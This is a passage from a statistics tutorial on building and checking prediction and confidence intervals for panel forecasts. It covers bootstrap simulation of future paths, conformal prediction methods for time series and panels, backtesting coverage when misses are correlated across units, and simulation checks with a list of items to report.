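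Drawing from all past months also ignores the current state of the market. Suppose the common shock has a standard deviation of 4 points in calm years and 9.2 in turbulent ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. An interval of ±13.9 then covers nearly every calm month but only about 87% of the turbulent ones. The usual fix is to divide each month's residuals by a volatility forecast for that month, draw from the rescaled residuals, and multiply by next month's volatility forecast. If shocks persist, the centre of the interval also needs adjusting. If the autocorrelation is 0.5 and last month's shock was −10, the analyst should lower next month's forecast by 5 points, and the interval around it narrows to about ±12.

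### Several periods ahead

When past outcomes are predictors, a forecast for several periods ahead depends on outcomes that have not happened yet. Replacing those outcomes with their forecasts gives the correct expected value for a linear model but not for a nonlinear one. Suppose a building's expected use in a month equals the previous month's use or 10 units, whichever is larger. If next month's use will be either 6 or 14 with equal probability, its forecast is 10, and feeding 10 into the model gives 10 for the following month. The true expected use for that month is 12, the average of 10 and 14.

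Wu and Politis avoid this by simulating future paths. The analyst starts from the latest observed values, adds a randomly drawn residual to the fitted value for the next period, uses the result as a predictor for the period after, and continues to the chosen horizon. The average of many paths is the forecast that minimises squared error, and the median minimises absolute error. In a panel, the simulation must draw the residuals for all units from the same month at each step, and must draw blocks of consecutive months if the shocks persist.

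The spread of the simulated paths leaves out estimation error. To include it, the analyst also simulates paths from each refitted network, averages them to get that network's forecast, and subtracts that forecast from outcomes simulated with the original network. Estimation error matters more at long horizons because the same mistake about the expected return recurs every month. Its variance therefore grows with the square of the horizon, while the variance of independent shocks grows in proportion to the horizon. In the running example, estimation error makes up a share $h/(T+h)$ of the variance of the total return over $h$ months, which is 0.4% for one month, 5% for a year and 20% for five years. The interval for the sum of the next twelve monthly returns is about ±49 points.

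Twelve separate 90% intervals do not form a 90% band for the year. If the misses are independent, all twelve intervals contain the actual values in only 28% of years. To get a 90% band for the whole year, the analyst can widen the band until 90% of simulated paths stay inside it throughout.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is the main rival to the bootstrap for prediction intervals. Its split version needs only one trained model:

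1. Train the model on part of the data.
2. Compute the absolute forecast errors, called scores, on the remaining $n$ observations, the calibration set.
3. For a miss rate of $\alpha$, take the $k$-th smallest score, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus this score.

The method requires exchangeable data, meaning that any reordering of the observations is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ errors. With 19 calibration errors, the new error is the largest with probability 1/20, so an interval that extends from the forecast by the largest calibration error on each side has 95% coverage. With fewer than 19, no finite interval can guarantee 95%.

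The guarantee holds for any model and any error distribution. It holds even when the network is biased, because the calibration errors include the bias and widen the interval. But it applies only to the outcome and does not measure uncertainty about the conditional mean.

Small software mistakes can invalidate the coverage guarantee. Manokhin (2026), in *pyconformal*, audited thirteen Python and R packages on independent data and found about thirty faults, half of which lowered coverage or weakened a risk bound without warning. In two forecasting libraries, 90% intervals had 63% coverage with the default of two calibration windows. Coverage cannot be much higher with only two calibration scores, because a third score exceeds both one time in three. Manokhin distributes a competing package, but also found that the basic split-conformal routines of the main libraries met their target in every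 test.

### Versions for time series

Time series are not exchangeable, because their order matters. If the calibration months are calm and the next month falls in a turbulent period, the new error is likely to be larger than most of the calibration errors. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (Stocker, Małgorzewicz and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main remedies.

EnbPI, the ensemble-based method, trains perhaps 25 models on bootstrap samples. It computes each observation's error from the models that did not train on that observation, and it replaces old errors with new ones as outcomes arrive. In a panel, the bootstrap samples must leave out whole periods, as they must for a random forest.

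Adaptive conformal inference changes the miss rate it aims for after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers the working rate from 0.100 to 0.091, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it to 0.101. The long-run miss rate converges to the target however the data behave. But the guarantee only limits the gap to roughly $0.9/(\gamma T)$, which exceeds 1 after 60 months and therefore says nothing. It takes about 900 months to bring the limit down to 10 percentage points.

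Block methods treat stretches of consecutive observations, rather than single observations, as exchangeable. Weighted methods give recent or similar observations more influence on the threshold.

Stocker and colleagues compared these methods on simulated series of 900 observations, split equally among training, calibration and testing, with 50 repetitions and a 90% target. On three stationary processes, one of them with volatility that rises and falls, nearly all methods had coverage close to 90%. Only the block version, with blocks of two or three observations, fell visibly short. EnbPI gave the widest intervals.

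In another process, the mean jumped by one standard deviation of the noise at the start of the test period. Coverage dropped to about 84% with the standard split method but stayed near 90% with the adaptive and ensemble methods, and with weights that declined smoothly with the age of the errors. The result for the weights is hard to explain because, according to the paper, they apply only to errors from before the jump, which contain no sign of it.

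EnbPI did worse on real data. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (Sabashvili, 2026) compared eight kinds of interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead with automatically chosen ARIMA models. Five met the 90% coverage target, including the adaptive method and a plain formula that assumes normal errors. The three that missed it were EnbPI, a forecasting library's built-in conformal intervals, and a method that predicts the next error's quantile from recent errors. A simple split method that calibrates each horizon separately had the best combined score for width and misses, and the normal formula came second.

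The two comparisons differ in forecast horizon and settings, and probably in series length. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) notes that simulation studies in this field have used relatively long series, such as 2,000 or 6,000 observations. An analyst with 240 months of data has far fewer.

### Conformal prediction in a panel

With 60 calibration months, the 500 stocks supply 30,000 errors, and it is tempting to treat them all as exchangeable. Errors from the same month are linked, so they are not. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, solved the equivalent problem for pupils sampled from classrooms. Their method requires only that the groups are exchangeable with each other and that the members are exchangeable within each group. Applied to a panel with months as the groups, the threshold is

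$$Q_{1-\alpha}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{N_k}\frac{1}{(K+1)N_k}\,\delta_{s_{k,i}} + \frac{1}{K+1}\,\delta_{+\infty}\right),$$

where $s_{k,i}$ is the score of stock $i$ in month $k$, $\delta$ marks a point that carries the weight in front of it, and $Q_{1-\alpha}$ is the quantile. Each of the $K$ months has the same total weight. The last $1/(K+1)$ belongs to an infinitely large error that stands for the unseen new month.

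With 60 months and a 95% target, the threshold is the 96.6% quantile of the 30,000 scores, which gives about ±21.2 for a single stock instead of ±19.6. Coverage is at least 95% and at most $95\% + 2/61$, or 98.3%. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 calibration months, even with thousands of stocks. For the stocks' average return, each month's score is the absolute value of its average error, and the ordinary split method uses the 58th smallest of the 60 scores as the threshold.

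The coverage guarantee is an average over months, so it can hold even when nearly all the stocks' outcomes fall outside their intervals in a bad month. The next table shows the share of stocks that an interval of ±19.6 covers, by the size of the month's common shock. The intervals in both columns have 95% coverage over all months.

| Common shock, in standard deviations | Common share 0.5 | Common share 0.9 |
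| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.3% |

A lender with 500 similar loans, or a utility with 500 meters in one city, is much more exposed to the clustered misses in the bottom rows than to scattered misses. The interval for the total matters more to such a user than the 500 separate intervals.

Average coverage can also hide differences between series. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) distinguishes cross-sectional validity, which averages over series, from longitudinal validity, which holds within one series over time. It describes longitudinal validity as impossible to guarantee without assumptions about the distribution. *Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023) proves both kinds of validity, but only as the length of the series goes to infinity.

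*Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (Tu and Giesecke, 2026) measures the difference between average and unit-level coverage on four real panels. Tu and Giesecke trained one linear model on calibration units, kept it fixed, and computed 90% intervals for other units. Their method gives more weight to calibration units with similar characteristics and adapts the miss rate for each target unit. The table shows average coverage and coverage for the tenth of units with the lowest coverage, over 30 random splits.

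| Panel | Rounds | Split conformal: average | Worst tenth | Weighted and adaptive: average | Worst tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hourly US stock returns | 500 | 90.4% | 63.6% | 92.6% | 84.8% |
| Daily sales of retail items | 600 | 90.4% | 57.9% | 92.5% | 84.7% |
| Half-hourly household electricity | 600 | 90.2% | 64.6% | 93.5% | 85.8% |
| Tokyo stocks, calibrated on US stocks | 100 | 90.4% | 72.7% | 90.7% | 85.8% |

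The worst tenth of units, picked after the fact, tends to show coverage below 90% even when every unit's true coverage is 90%. If misses were unrelated over time, chance alone would put the worst tenth at about 85% after 100 rounds and 88% after 500. The weighted method therefore does about as well as can be expected on the Tokyo panel, but the shortfall on the hourly stocks is larger than chance would explain.

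In each round of these experiments, the calibration units' outcomes are known before the target is forecast, as when the US market closes before Tokyo opens. A common shock therefore shows up in the calibration errors in time to widen the interval. An analyst who forecasts next month's returns for all 500 stocks has no such early outcomes. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) covers the intermediate case, where outcomes are already known for some members of the new group, such as the first meters to send in their readings.

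Even with early reports, the units must be comparable. Tu and Giesecke prove that data from before the target's outcome cannot show whether its errors behave like those of its peers. They construct two panels that look identical until the outcome arrives, yet the interval's probability of missing the outcome is zero in one and one half in the other. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (2026) found coverage of 89.2%, below the 92.3% bound for exchangeable units, in a simulation where only one comparison unit shared the target's signal. Dividing the errors by an estimate of their size raised coverage to 93.0%.

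### Backtesting a prediction interval

A backtest makes forecasts for past months using only the data available at the time and counts how often the intervals contained the outcomes. Its precision depends mainly on the number of months. If two stocks' misses in the same month have a correlation of $r$, then $N$ stocks over $P$ test months carry as much information as

$$\frac{N P}{1 + (N-1)\,r}$$

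independent forecasts, provided that misses are unrelated over time. The next table applies this to 95% intervals over 60 months.

| What the interval covers | Correlation of misses | Equivalent independent forecasts | Standard error of measured coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 stocks, no common shock | 0 | 30,000 | 0.1 points |
| 500 stocks, common share 0.5 | 0.14 | 420 | 1.1 points |
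| 500 stocks, common share 0.9 | 0.57 | 105 | 2.1 points |
| Average of the 500 stocks | none | 60 | 2.8 points |

The panel with a common share of 0.5 behaves much more like 60 trials than 30,000. Expanding it to 5,000 stocks adds only about five equivalent forecasts, while adding another 60 months would double their number. An analyst who used the 0.1-point standard error would take a measured coverage of 94% as proof of a fault, although it is within one correct standard error of the target.

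A 95% interval for the average of the stocks should miss about three times in 60 months. Seven or more misses is a reasonable threshold for concluding that coverage is too low, since an interval with correct coverage reaches it in only 3% of backtests. This test detects an interval with 85% coverage about 80% of the time, but one with 90% coverage only about 40% of the time. Detecting 90% coverage 80% of the time takes about 150 months. The naive interval's failure is obvious much sooner, because it misses in about 54 of the 60 months.

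Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, give a standard error that allows for misses that follow one another. For an interval calibrated on $n$ periods and tested on the next $m$, it is

$$\sigma_{\text{cov}}\sqrt{\frac1n + \frac1m}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{cov}}^2$ is the variance of the hit-or-miss indicator plus all its covariances over time. The analyst estimates it from the averages of non-overlapping blocks in the calibration period. The $1/n$ term arises because a different calibration sample would have given a different width.

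Suppose a utility's 90% intervals for electricity demand contained the actual demand in 85% of test months. With 60 calibration months, 60 test months and misses that are independent from month to month, the standard error of measured coverage is 5.5 points, so a 5-point shortfall is unremarkable. If forecast errors have very long memory, measured coverage is no longer normally distributed, and Zhai and colleagues replace the standard-error formula with repeated calibration and testing on blocks of past data.

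Their proofs cover a single series. For a panel, the natural extension is to treat the share of stocks covered each month as the series. In the example with a common share of 0.5, this monthly coverage has a standard deviation of about 8 points, so 60 calibration and 60 test months give a standard error of 1.5 points. Monthly coverage is worth plotting in any case, because the plot shows whether the misses were spread evenly or all came in one crash.

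### Checking a confidence interval by simulation

None of this works for a confidence interval, because the expected return it is meant to cover is never observed. In a backtest, even the correct interval of ±0.9 would miss about 90% of monthly returns. The average return over many months gets closer to the expected return, but slowly. The average over the next 20 years has a standard error of 0.46, as large as the forecast's, and would provide only one trial of coverage.

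The remaining option is to build an artificial world in which the analyst knows the truth, and to make it resemble the real data:

1. Choose a function $g_0$ as the true conditional mean, such as the trained network, and keep the real predictors, including the dates on which firms enter and leave.
2. Estimate the error structure from held-out residuals. This includes the size, tails and persistence of the common shocks, the exposures of different kinds of stock, any lasting unit effects and the idiosyncratic variances.
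3. Generate a panel of outcomes from $g_0$ and newly drawn errors.
4. Run the entire procedure on this panel, including tuning, training and the bootstrap, with the settings used on the real data.
5. For each forecast of interest, record whether the interval contains the value that $g_0$ gives.
6. Repeat the third to fifth steps, and report the share of panels in which the interval contained the truth.

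The forecasts should include single stocks and differences between portfolios as well as the market average. One set of panels is enough for all of them.

The simulation should not build in the assumptions it is meant to test. If the artificial errors come from the same wild bootstrap that produces the intervals, the intervals will appear to have good coverage even if real shocks persist for months. Drawing the errors from a fitted factor model with persistent, heavy-tailed shocks is a tougher test. Similarly, if the true function $g_0$ is a network of the same size as the one being tested, the simulation has no approximation bias. A second run that takes $g_0$ from another method, such as boosted trees, allows for this bias.

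Liao and colleagues calibrated their simulation to 36 months without a severe crash, so an analyst worried about crashes needs a longer record.

It helps to repeat the exercise with different panel sizes and without the common shocks. *Panel Quantile Regression with Common Shocks* (2026) does this for coefficient intervals in panels that grow from 100 units over 10 periods to 1,000 units over 100. With common shocks, the coverage of the usual intervals got worse as the panels grew, while the coverage of intervals that allow for the shocks improved. Without the shocks, the coverage of these robust intervals stayed close to 95%, so allowing for shocks did little harm.

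Even with the k-step bootstrap, a full simulation with 1,000 artificial panels takes as much computing as 3,000 original training runs, or three per panel. With 200 panels, the standard error of a 95% coverage rate is 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a drop in coverage to 85% but not to 93%.

A shortcut reduces the work to about 260 training runs. The analyst trains the network on 200 panels without any bootstrap, which gives the forecast's bias and, to within about 5%, its true standard deviation. The analyst then bootstraps 30 of the panels and compares the average bootstrap standard error with the true standard deviation. If the average standard error is 0.8 times the true standard deviation and there is no bias, a nominal 95% interval has about 88% coverage.

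### What to report

A reader can judge an interval only if the analyst reports how it was made and tested:

- The target, whether conditional mean or outcome, with the units and the horizon it applies to.
- The numbers of units and periods, and the estimated common, unit and idiosyncratic variances from held-out residuals.
- The autocorrelation of the period averages.
- The resampling unit, the block length, and the standard errors under other block lengths.
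- The number of draws and of epochs per refit, with the evidence that more epochs would not widen the interval.
- Whether the interval includes training randomness and tuning.
- The closed-form standard error next to the bootstrap one.
- For a prediction interval, the number of test periods, the average coverage with a standard error that treats periods as the trials, the worst period and the worst-covered units.
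- For a confidence interval, the assumed truth and error structure of the simulation, the number of artificial panels, and the coverage for each type of forecast.
- For a conformal interval, the number of calibration periods and the software version.
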